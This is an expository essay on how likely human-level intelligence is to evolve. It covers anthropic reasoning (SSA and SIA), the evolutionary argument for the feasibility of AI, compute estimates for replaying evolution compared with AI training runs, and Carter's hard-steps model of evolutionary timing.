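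The Neanderthals' disappearance fits blocking better. They died out within several thousand years of modern humans arriving in Europe, and Mills and colleagues raise the possibility that humans "pulled up the ladder" by driving such relatives to extinction. Researchers still dispute how much humans contributed, since Neanderthals also lived in small, scattered groups and faced an unstable climate. If humans were responsible, blocking reduced the number of human-level species from two or more to one, but those species all belonged to a single branch of apes.

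### What changed after the split from chimpanzees

If the last step to human-level intelligence was improbable, knowing what changed should help explain why. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected of a primate brain its size. It reached that size mostly because the brain's fast growth in the womb continues into infancy, through changes in how a few genes are regulated. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* therefore describes the human brain as more or less a scaled-up version of other primates' brains.

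A human brain built like other primate brains could still have exceptional abilities. No other living primate has a brain nearly as large, so nobody knows what a chimpanzee's brain could do at more than three times its volume. Size is not the only factor, though. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative from Indonesia, had a brain smaller than a chimpanzee's but made tools as advanced as those of relatives with brains three times as large. Some of its skill may have come from a tradition passed down by larger-brained ancestors.

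In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees got about 68% right, and the orangutans about 59%. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing hand to find food, the children got about 74% right, while the apes got between 33% and 36%. Children are better than chimpanzees at learning from other people before they are any better at dealing with objects, and Herrmann's team concluded that humans do not simply have more of every mental ability.

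The social gap between children and apes is large, but the test favoured children. A human ran it for every species, so only the children were reading cues from their own species. The equal scores on physical problems are also open to question, because monkeys and ravens came close to apes on much of this battery, so it may be too coarse to detect real differences. Two-year-olds are also at the start of a long development, so testing them can't show whether older children pull ahead through general ability, culture or both.

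Many researchers think that cumulative culture did most of the work from there. It lets people use inventions that none of them could have made alone. Small improvements in copying can have large effects. Suppose each generation adds 2 useful skills and forgets a share f of those it inherited. The stock of skills stops growing when losses equal gains, at

stock = 2 / f

Suppose each generation invents two new skills and learns most or some of the previous generation's. If half the old skills are lost each generation, the stock settles at 4, but if only 1% are lost, it settles at 200, even though nobody has become more inventive. A modest improvement in the ability to learn from others could therefore have turned an ape with a few traditions into a species with technology.

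Two experiments in 2024 challenged the view that only humans can learn from others what they could not invent. Bridges and colleagues built a box in which bumblebees could reach sugar only by pushing away one tab and then another. No untrained bee opened it alone, even with up to 24 days of access. To train demonstrators, the researchers had to reward the first push as well, then later remove that reward. About a third of the bees that then watched a demonstrator learned both steps. Van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary, 66 animals in all, a box that released peanuts when an animal held open a drawer, put in a ball and shut it. None got the peanuts in three months. After the researchers taught one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned how.

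These results weaken the claim that only humans can copy what they could not invent themselves. They do not show that bees or chimpanzees build on what they copy, since humans supplied the solution in both cases and no animal improved on it. Failing to invent something in a few months, or a few weeks for the bees, is also weak evidence that a species could never invent it.

Later in 2024, Morgan and Feldman argued that animal cultures can be cumulative too, and that human culture stands out because it is open-ended, meaning it can keep growing in new directions. New Caledonian crows fit this argument. Their leaf tools vary between places in ways that suggest gradual improvement on an older design, but Mussini sees no sign that the improvement could continue without limit.

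If this is right, the rare event may have been crossing a threshold rather than evolving a new mental organ. That step would be biologically small, but not necessarily likely. In simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, runaway culture appeared under only a narrow range of settings.

### Telling the explanations apart

New evidence could separate the three explanations, though some of it would be hard to get.

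| Explanation | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability | Many lineages with good copying and high general ability that stay at the same level for tens of millions of years with no rival above them | A second origin in a distant lineage, on Earth or elsewhere |
| Blocking | Signs that other lineages were advancing until humans arrived and then stopped or died out | Lineages that made no progress on lands humans had not reached |
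| Lost traces | Tools or other remains from an extinct lineage outside the human family | A good fossil record of likely ancestors, with no rise in brain size |

Archaeologists can already look for some evidence of a second origin at Neanderthal sites. If Neanderthal tools grew steadily more complex before *Homo sapiens* reached Europe, cumulative culture was advancing in a lineage that had separated from ours. To count that as a second origin, archaeologists would also have to show that the tools of our common ancestor with Neanderthals had not been improving in the same way.

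## What our own existence can and cannot show

The only known case of human-level intelligence is our own, and it is not a random sample, because anyone who asks how likely such intelligence is must live on a planet where it evolved. Some writers on AI have nevertheless treated our evolution as evidence that intelligence is fairly easy to produce, and concluded that engineers can probably produce it too.

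### The argument from evolution to AI

The roboticist Moravec (1976) made an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He wrote that if something is too difficult for our technology to build, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature, and that if we do find it in nature, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. The first half of his rule was already doubtful, since no engineer in 1976 could build a bacterium. The second half is more plausible, but designing an equally good one could still take engineers a thousand years.

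The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution could do that, so can we before long, meaning within centuries. His reason for the second is that engineers can plan ahead and evolution cannot. He admitted that critics could reply that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. To rule out such luck, he proposed changing the first premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". That makes the second premise easier to defend but the first harder, because our existence shows that evolution produced us but not whether it needed extraordinary luck.

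Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated the steps further:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

They accept the first step and are willing to grant the last, so the argument depends on steps 2 and 3. "Hard" here refers to the chance that human-level intelligence evolves anywhere on a planet with life. In their easy scenario, brains can improve smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to ours, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In their hard scenario, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does.

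### Every civilisation finds that it evolved

Step 2 fails as a direct inference because people in both scenarios would observe the same thing. However rare intelligence is, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain observers.

In the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman imagines an engineer who sees that both sonar and intelligence evolved on Earth and concludes that they are about equally difficult. The engineer can sensibly infer that sonar is not very hard to evolve, because if it were, we would probably live on a planet without it. But we could not live on a planet without intelligence, so its presence here is much weaker evidence that it is easy to evolve.

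The objection has full force only if the universe is large enough. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) puts the number of planets in the observable universe at probably no more than 10²⁴. If no others existed, and one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produced intelligence, the chance of anyone existing would be about one in 10⁹⁷⁶. Our existence would then be overwhelming evidence against the hard scenario. But in some cosmological theories the universe is infinite, so even the rarest civilisation arises somewhere. A milder version of the hard scenario doesn't need an infinite universe. If one planet in a trillion produced intelligence, 10²⁴ planets would still produce a trillion civilisations, all of which might wrongly infer that intelligence is common.

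### Two rules that disagree

Philosophers have proposed two main rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from your reference class, a chosen group of observers such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence that favours hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do, other things being equal.

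Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room. You know all this, and you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

With SSA, you start at 50% for heads. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are. Your room number is therefore 100 times as likely after heads, and the probability of heads rises to 100/101. With SIA, you start by thinking that tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Your room number is again 100 times as likely after heads, so the probability of heads rises to 50%.

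| What you know | Chance of heads with SSA | Chance of heads with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| The setup, but not your room | 50% | 1% |
| You are in one of the first ten rooms | 99% | 50% |

Suppose a universe has a million planets with life, and that half of them produce a civilisation in the easy case but only five do in the hard case. Suppose also that the two cases seem equally likely at first and that all civilisations are the same size. With SSA and a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, our existence doesn't change the odds, since every such being in either case finds that it evolved. With SIA, the easy case becomes 100,000 times as likely as the hard one, because it contains 100,000 times as many civilisations. If biologists then found evidence that favoured the hard case by 1,000 to 1, the easy case would still be 100 times as likely.

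SIA does not favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because we observe that our planet took about 4.5 billion years to produce us and that no aliens have arrived. Few civilisations would observe this if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere. If computers can simulate conscious beings, a few advanced civilisations might create most of the observers in the universe, and the number of planets where intelligence evolved would matter much less. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most of the resources for creating observers go unused.

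The main objection to SIA is that it nearly settles a question about biology before anyone has looked at the biological evidence. In the original hard scenario, SIA favours easy intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all other evidence favoured hard intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it isn't hard. SIA also implies that if you assign any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, you must become certain that you live in one.

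SSA has a different weakness. Its results depend on the reference class, which philosophers have no agreed way to choose. If the class in the coin toss includes only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 50%. SSA also leads to the doomsday argument. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and you are among the first 200 billion. Under SSA, being this early is 1,000 times more likely if the smaller total is correct, which is strong evidence that humanity will end fairly soon. Many people find this absurd, and several philosophers have proposed SIA partly because it cancels the effect.

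### Evidence from outside our own ancestry

Under SSA, the details of evolution matter, but only some of them are free of observer selection bias. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* limits claims of high probability to evolutionary steps outside our ancestral line. Our ancestors had to evolve neurons for us to be here, but we could have existed without bats evolving echolocation. If echolocation occurs on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and both figures initially seem equally likely, finding it on Earth makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one.

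The same reasoning applies to octopuses and crows. Our existence did not require other descendants of the worm-like ancestor we share with them to become good learners or use tools. Some did, which is evidence that these abilities are not extremely hard to evolve from such an ancestor.

How much this should change anyone's mind depends on where else the difficulty might lie. Suppose you give a 50% chance to intelligence being easy and divide the other 50% equally among five places where a nearly impossible step might lie: the origin of life, complex cells, neurons, the path from worm to crow, and the path from crow to human. Convergent evolution rules out the fourth, so the other chances rise in proportion. The chance that intelligence is easy rises only from 50% to 56%. But an engineer doesn't have to reinvent life or the cell, so the last two paths matter most for AI. The chance that one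 of them contains the impossible step falls from 20% to 11%.

Shulman and Bostrom give three reasons for caution. One is that other animals' minds may not scale up to human-level intelligence. Nobody can turn a chess program's methods into human-level intelligence, and if an octopus's brain has a similar limit, we can infer little from how easily it evolved about how hard it was for ours to evolve. This is a serious possibility, because tests of behaviour rarely show how an animal solves a problem.

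The common ancestor may also have been extraordinarily lucky. All these lineages inherited neurons from it, and they may also have inherited a less visible feature that let brains grow more capable later, much as animals with very different eyes inherited the same light-sensing proteins. The need for such luck would be less of an obstacle to AI than to evolution, because engineers can dissect nervous systems and copy what they find. But they might not notice the feature that matters, and so leave it out of their models of neurons.

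Finally, we know of only one case of the step from animals like crows to human-level intelligence, so this step could be the nearly impossible one. But Shulman and Bostrom also allow that the first species to make the step might block others from making it. Most civilisations would then have no equals on their own planet, even if the step were easy.

The timing of evolution provides some further evidence about hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom find that, under SSA, the combined evidence from timing and convergence is mixed but perhaps moderately supports the claim that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Shulman adds in his slides that the evidence is not strong enough to override very different starting views. That seems right, since someone who began with a 1% chance of easy intelligence in the five-place example would still be near 1% after learning about octopuses and crows.

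### From what evolution did to what engineers can do

Even if human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, step 3 still has to connect evolution with engineering. Shulman treats evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. Natural selection tests random changes near existing designs, while engineers can use theory and plan ahead, so engineers should usually need less searching. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were hard for evolution but fairly easy for an industrial civilisation.

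These examples show only that engineers are sometimes much better than evolution. Shulman and Bostrom say that optimism about AI researchers needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that if that evidence were strong enough, we could expect researchers to build human-level AI even if intelligence had been extremely difficult to evolve, and the evolutionary argument would be unnecessary. The argument is therefore most useful when confidence in engineers is moderate.

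Another version of the argument does not rely on engineers' insight. Programmers could let artificial creatures evolve on a computer until intelligence appeared, as it did on Earth. This would require enough computing power to match the relevant part of evolution.

### How much computation evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate every nervous system that has existed. They started with 10¹⁹ living insects, gave each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied the result by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second, while a highly detailed one can take about ten billion. A computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year.

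The lower figure looks too low. The least demanding model in the paper would need about one operation per neuron per second. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years in a single year would then take about 10³⁴ operations per second, a thousand times the published minimum.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the published range equals 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra later made a simpler estimate. She assumed that all the animals alive at any moment together performed 10²⁵ operations per second, which gives 10⁴¹ operations over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, this was one of six biological comparisons that Cotra used to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI system. Another was the computation a human brain performs while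 it matures, which would be about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

One of the largest published estimates for an actual training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

| Process | Total operations |
|---|---|
| K computer, the fastest in the world when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, running for a year | 3 × 10²³ |
| One human brain for 30 years | 10²⁴ |
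| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Neural evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's published minimum | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| Neural evolution, Cotra | 10⁴¹ |
| Neural evolution, minimum recalculated from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Neural evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's maximum | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Cotra's figure is about 200 trillion times the estimate for Grok 4. Developers do not always publish how much computation they use, and newer models may have needed more, but Cotra's figure would still be two trillion times that of a run 100 times as large. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers had been improving tenfold every 6.7 years. At that pace, computers would improve by a factor of about 10¹⁵ in a century, just enough to take the K computer to the bottom of their published range.

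A programmer could probably manage with far less computation than evolution used. Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody has a good basis for choosing among these. Whether the project is feasible depends on the size of the reduction. Starting from Cotra's figure, a reduction of 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10³⁶ operations, which is still far too many, while a reduction of 15 leaves 10²⁶, less than the estimate for Grok 4.

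The forecaster Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counted only the computation inside nervous systems. Evolution tested animals in a physical world, which a programmer would also have to simulate. How much this adds to the total depends on how realistic that world must be. No computer could run a simulation that had to follow every molecule. But Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, and if they are right, simulating it could take fairly little computation.

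Luck could raise the total too. If only one planet in a million produces human-level intelligence, a programmer should expect to replay evolution about a million times, which raises Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021), which also estimates the computation needed to evolve intelligence, acknowledges that its figure doesn't account for whether nature was lucky or unlucky. Sempere notes that the evolution estimate counts for only 10% of Cotra's final forecast, but he takes it seriously because he thinks that rerunning evolution, or using as much computation as it did, would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. But that is step 2 again, which evolution's success on Earth cannot establish.

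### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that training a model is too unlike evolving a species for one to predict the other. He mainly disputes the idea that AI will become vastly more capable in one sudden jump because humans did.

In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Human culture then allowed people to pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 was passed on, Pope calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He thinks this explains the jump in human abilities without any sudden improvement in the brain.

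AI developers spend most of their computation on long training runs in which the learning builds up. They do not train a model for billions of steps, delete it, and keep only a slight change to the design of the next one. So they have no similar waste to eliminate, and Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump. He concludes that if the cause of the human jump is absent from AI development, forecasters should not use evolution to predict how fast AI will develop.

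One reply is that AI research has something like evolution's slow outer loop. Researchers try out network designs and training methods, keep the better ones and start again. On this view, decades of research correspond to evolution, and a single training run corresponds to an animal's life. Pope answers that the balance between selection and learning is completely different. He doubts that all the computation OpenAI used to tune the design of its GPT-4 model matched that of the final training run, whereas animals did billions of steps of learning for each step of selection. This is a good answer, because his explanation depends on that imbalance and not on whether an outer loop exists.

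A stronger reply, which Pope accepts, is that AI could speed up suddenly for reasons specific to AI. AI systems might help to design better AI systems, or seek out the data they would learn most from. He expects such changes to be less abrupt than the human one, but his objection can't rule them out, because it removes only one of the arguments for a jump.

His objection barely weakens Chalmers's argument, which doesn't depend on engineers copying evolution's method. Birds were good evidence that something heavier than air could fly, even though aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Pope's account even helps the case for AI in one respect. If evolution discarded almost everything that animals learned, a better method would need far less computation than evolution used.

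### What has changed since 2012

Grok 4's developers are estimated to have used as much computation as the K computer could have performed in about 1,600 years. Like other developers of large language models, they used it to train a neural network mostly on material that people had made, not to simulate evolution. The version of the argument that relied on simulated evolution still fails for lack of computing power, but this matters much less now that researchers have found a way to build capable systems with less computation.

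The broader conclusion, that engineers can probably produce human-level AI, has become easier to defend without appealing to evolution. In 2010, Chalmers thought it more likely than not that such AI would exist before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to critics, he was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption (SIA), but thought that worries about luck and complexity made it best to give evolution a secondary role, behind the argument that engineers could one day simulate a human brain.

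Forecasters now have more direct evidence than either argument provides. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put artificial general intelligence in the 2030s. It defines this as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The latest large expert survey it cites gives a median date of 2047 for a stricter standard, 13 years earlier than a survey conducted a year before. The report stresses that all these methods have serious weaknesses, and no forecast of this kind has yet reached its target date. Language models drafted most of the report, which is itself a small piece of evidence.

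Progress in AI has not shown that human intelligence was easy to evolve. Engineers may succeed at something that took extraordinary luck in nature, as they did with nuclear fission. Today's models also learn from the writing of an already intelligent species, which our ancestors could not do.

One form of the hard scenario holds that workable designs for intelligence are extremely rare and that no smooth path leads to them. If fairly simple training methods produce broader abilities as networks and their training grow, that counts somewhat against this form, because at least one smooth path exists for part of the way. How general those abilities are remains disputed. A network that became broadly capable without any human writing, images or demonstrations would be much better evidence, because its abilities could not have come from minds that evolution had already produced.

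## What the timing of evolution shows

The date humans appeared is evidence about how easily human-level intelligence evolves, although our existence alone cannot show that it evolves easily. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and complex life probably has only about another billion years before the brightening Sun makes the planet unlivable. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that such a late arrival is a sign that intelligent life is very unlikely to evolve.

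### Carter's coincidence

Carter compared the time evolution takes to produce intelligent observers with the time a planet stays habitable. The first depends on mutation, selection and luck, while the second depends mainly on how fast the planet's star burns hydrogen, which has nothing to do with biology. One time could therefore easily be a million times longer than the other. But the figures Carter used, about 5 billion years for Earth's age and 10 billion for the Sun's hydrogen-burning life, differ only by a factor of two.

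He considered three possibilities, as Mills and colleagues recount. If intelligence usually evolves in far less time than a star keeps a planet habitable, our planet should be much younger. For example, if it took 100 million years on average, the chance that it would still not have evolved after 4.5 billion years is exp(−45), or less than one in ten billion billion. If it usually takes about as long as the star allows, the dates fit, but only because the durations of two unrelated processes happen to match. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do must produce them while the planet is still habitable. Those observers would typically find that much of their planet's habitable period had already passed.

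Carter preferred the third possibility. His reasoning treats humans as a random sample of intelligent observers, as the Self-Sampling Assumption does. It also assumes that nothing in the planet's history slowed evolution, and this second assumption became the main point of dispute.

### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

Carter supposed that the path to intelligence contains a few hard steps, each expected to take longer than the time available. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) compares this to throwing two sixes in a row with dice, which is easy in hundreds of throws but counts as a hard step if there is time for only a dozen.

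The mathematics is short. Suppose a step happens at a low rate λ. The chance that it has happened by time t is then close to λt. Two steps have both happened by t with a chance of about λ₁t × λ₂t, but only half of those cases have them in the right order, which leaves λ₁λ₂t²/2. For n steps, only one order in n! is right, so the chance is λ₁λ₂…λₙtⁿ/n!. Dividing this by the chance of finishing within the whole habitable period T gives the share of successful planets that have finished by t:

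share finished by t = (t/T)ⁿ

The rates have cancelled out, so the share depends on how many hard steps there are and not on how hard they are. On successful planets, the steps fall across the habitable period like n points thrown at random onto a line. They divide it into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the last gap is the time left over after the final step:

expected time left = T/(n + 1)

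In *The Great Filter*, the economist Hanson (1998) illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The first lock has one dial of ten numbers, the second has two dials, and so on up to five. The burglar has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening all five in time. The last column below covers only the cases in which the burglar succeeds.

| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
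|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

In the successful hours, the easy locks take about their usual time. The fifth lock is ten times as hard as the fourth, yet both take 0.24 hours on average, because if either had taken much longer, the hour would have ended in failure. Someone who saw only the successful hours could not tell which of the two was harder.

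Cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953. Hanson, Martin and colleagues point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that the chance of having a tumour that needs n rare mutations should rise with the nth power of age. Cancer data have confirmed this kind of power law, and researchers sometimes use it to work out the number of mutations. This supports the mathematics, but the model is harder to test on evolution because we have only one planet to study instead of thousands of patients.

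### How many steps fit the date

Let t be 4.5 billion years and T be 5.6 billion, which leaves 1.1 billion years of habitability.

| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish by 4.5 billion years | Expected time left (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 65% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 42% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 22% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.3 |

Four hard steps match the remaining time almost exactly, but this is weak evidence that there were four. Our date of arrival is about three-quarters as likely with two steps as with the best-fitting number, and about half as likely with one. The date is much better evidence against large numbers of steps, because with 20, nearly all successful planets would produce observers later than ours did.

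The estimate also depends on how long Earth will stay habitable. Carter first proposed one or two hard steps, when he expected Earth to stay habitable for another 5 billion years. By 2007, climate models had reduced that time to about 1 billion years, and Carter raised his estimate to five or six steps. He added that two steps would be a better estimate if the remaining time turned out to be 2 billion years or more.

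Newer work comes close to that condition. The usual prediction is that rocks will weather faster as the Earth gets hotter, removing carbon dioxide from the air until plants starve. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, used recent evidence that weathering depends less on temperature than earlier models assumed. In their model, plants grow more slowly as carbon dioxide falls, so their roots break down less rock, and carbon dioxide then falls more slowly or may even rise. Land plants survive for up to another 1.86 billion years, until heat kills them. Since the expected gap between steps equals the expected time left, they estimate the number of steps by dividing the time already used by the time remaining. The result is 4.4/1.86, or about 2.4 steps, compared with the four or five that they attribute to Carter, the Earth scientist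 Andrew Watson (2008) and others.

The longer estimate optimistically assumes that plants can tolerate 65°C. That is the record for a grass that survives in hot volcanic soil with the help of a fungus, which must itself carry a virus. Using the traditional limit of 50°C shortens the remaining time by a few hundred million years. The model also uses a single average temperature for the whole planet. The number of hard steps could therefore plausibly be anywhere from one to seven or so.

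### From the first nervous systems to humans

The same formula can limit the number of hard steps in the evolution of brains. No such step could happen before there were nerve cells. If nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago and 1.1 billion years remain, hard steps that needed them had 1.7 billion years in which to happen, and on Earth they took at most 0.6 billion. Among planets that complete k such steps, the share that finish as early as we did is

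(0.6/1.7)ᵏ

This comes to 35% for one step, 12% for two, 4% for three and 0.5% for five. The timing is easily consistent with one hard step, two are possible, and several are unlikely. A longer future for plants would lower these figures, because our ancestors would then have finished even earlier in the available period. With 1.86 billion years remaining, they fall to 24% for one step, 6% for two and 1.5% for three.

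The timing of evolution almost rules out the possibility that a human brain required a hundred separate inventions, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the life of a planet. The brain could still have required thousands of easier improvements, because each could happen soon enough to leave time for the next.

Humans split from chimpanzees 6 to 7 million years ago, but a rare change in the brain might have been possible for hundreds of millions of years before that and simply happened to occur after the split. The short time since the split is therefore no argument against one hard step. A second hard step would have had to follow the first within 7 million years, although about 1.1 billion were available, and the chance of that is about 0.6%. If the first change could happen only in a large-brained ape, it also had little time to occur, and even one hard step becomes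 difficult to fit in.

Convergent evolution in crows, apes and octopuses is evidence against a hard step between simple nervous systems and high general ability. If there is one hard step in the evolution of intelligence, it more likely lies between high general ability and human-level intelligence, or in something that the shared ancestor of these animals already had.

Intelligence can be hard to evolve even if it takes only a few steps. On planets where intelligence evolves, a single step with a one-in-a-trillion chance would have the same timing as one with a one-in-a-hundred chance. Graham and colleagues accept that intelligent life could be extremely rare even if it required only one hard step.

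Catastrophes could also weaken the limit on the number of steps. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall add catastrophes that can undo earlier steps to Carter's model. Disasters might, for example, wipe out the most advanced lineages on some planets every 100 million years on average. If intelligence needed three more hard steps, it would appear mostly on planets where all three occurred in a single gap between disasters. Observers there would see three steps close together and wrongly conclude that they could not all have been hard. Vertebrates and their brains survived all of Earth's mass extinctions, so it is unclear how much progress towards intelligence such events have undone.

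### Which steps might have been hard

Carter's first list of hard steps had two entries, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed ten. Under their rules, a hard step must be essential for intelligence, have happened only once and depend on many genes. They required many genes because they thought such a trait was unlikely to disappear from a lineage without leaving traces in its descendants.

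Mills and colleagues compared eight lists published between 1983 and 2021, merging entries that overlapped.

| Candidate | Lists that include it |
|---|---|
| Origin of life | 8 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 5 |
| Complex cells with a nucleus | 6 |
| Animals, or complex bodies made of many cells | 4 |
| Humans or human intelligence | 8 |

Six of the eight lists have no step between the first animals and humans. One of the other two includes animal intelligence as a separate step. The lists come mostly from physicists, astronomers and Earth scientists, so their agreement does not reflect close study of how brains evolved. But it is consistent with the timing limit, which allows about one hard step in that period.

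In 2008 Watson took his steps from the "major transitions in evolution", a list that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry had drawn up for another purpose. Mills and colleagues call this a category error. The modern version of the list covers cases in which separate organisms join into a larger one or into a tightly organised colony. It therefore includes naked mole-rat colonies, which played no part in human evolution, and leaves out the origin of humans.

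Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, also tried to estimate how long the steps usually take. They counted four: life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They used a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of possible waiting times and gives more weight to those that better fit the dates of these steps. They chose a starting range meant to favour no particular answer. They found that the expected waits probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

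The first half of that result is more secure than the second. We can tell from the dates that a wait of 10 million years fits them badly. But once a wait is much longer than a planet's lifetime, making it longer does not change the expected dates, as the fourth and fifth locks show. So any conclusion about how many orders of magnitude are involved depends largely on the range of waiting times the researchers started with.

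The date when life began on Earth is weak evidence of how easily life starts. Many people take life's early appearance as a sign that it starts easily, but *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) argues that on any planet with observers, life had to start early enough to leave time for them to evolve. Life may have begun anywhere from 36 million to 800 million years after Earth became habitable. Graham and colleagues calculate that if the origin of life was the first of two hard steps, a date as unusual as 36 million years would occur on 2.9% of planets where observers evolve. If it was the first of five, the figure would be 6.5%. A date of 800 million years would not be surprising in either case.

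### Windows of habitability

Mills and colleagues argue that conditions on Earth held evolution back. Carter had written that it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, but they reply that Earth historians can easily think of several. For most of its history, Earth was unfit for humans, and for much of it, unfit for animals or complex cells too.

Oxygen is their main example. Earth's air had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. The table gives their estimates of how much oxygen each kind of life needs.

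| Candidate step | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air reliably had that much |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | About 2.2 billion years ago, or earlier |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed |
| Humans | 53–59% | About 400 million years ago |
| Technology based on fire | About 88% | About 400 million years ago |

The figure for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently. On this account, Earth has been habitable for humans for only the last 9% of its history. Earth became habitable for each kind of life in turn, and evolution may then have produced that kind fairly quickly. The steps would be spread out because the environment changed slowly, so their dates would not be evidence that any step was improbable.

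The hard-steps formula gives a similar answer if we count time from when the human window opened. If that window opened 400 million years ago and will stay open for another billion years, we arrived 29% of the way through it, which is not late. This timing gives no reason to believe in a hard step since the window opened, but it doesn't exclude one either, because 29% of planets with a single hard step would have finished by then.

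The evidence that low oxygen delayed evolution is fairly good for complex cells, which probably needed oxygen for breathing and for making certain fats, but much weaker for animals. By some estimates there was enough oxygen hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils. If so, something else must have delayed animals. However, one experiment suggests that a little oxygen might have been worse for large bodies than none, so low oxygen could still have delayed animals. Researchers grew clusters of yeast cells with no oxygen, with 27% of today's level and with 72%. The clusters grew considerably larger with no oxygen and at 72%, but stayed close to their original size at 27%. Mills and colleagues doubt how well this applies to animals, whose single-celled ancestors probably had whip-like tails that could have moved water and oxygen through a colony.

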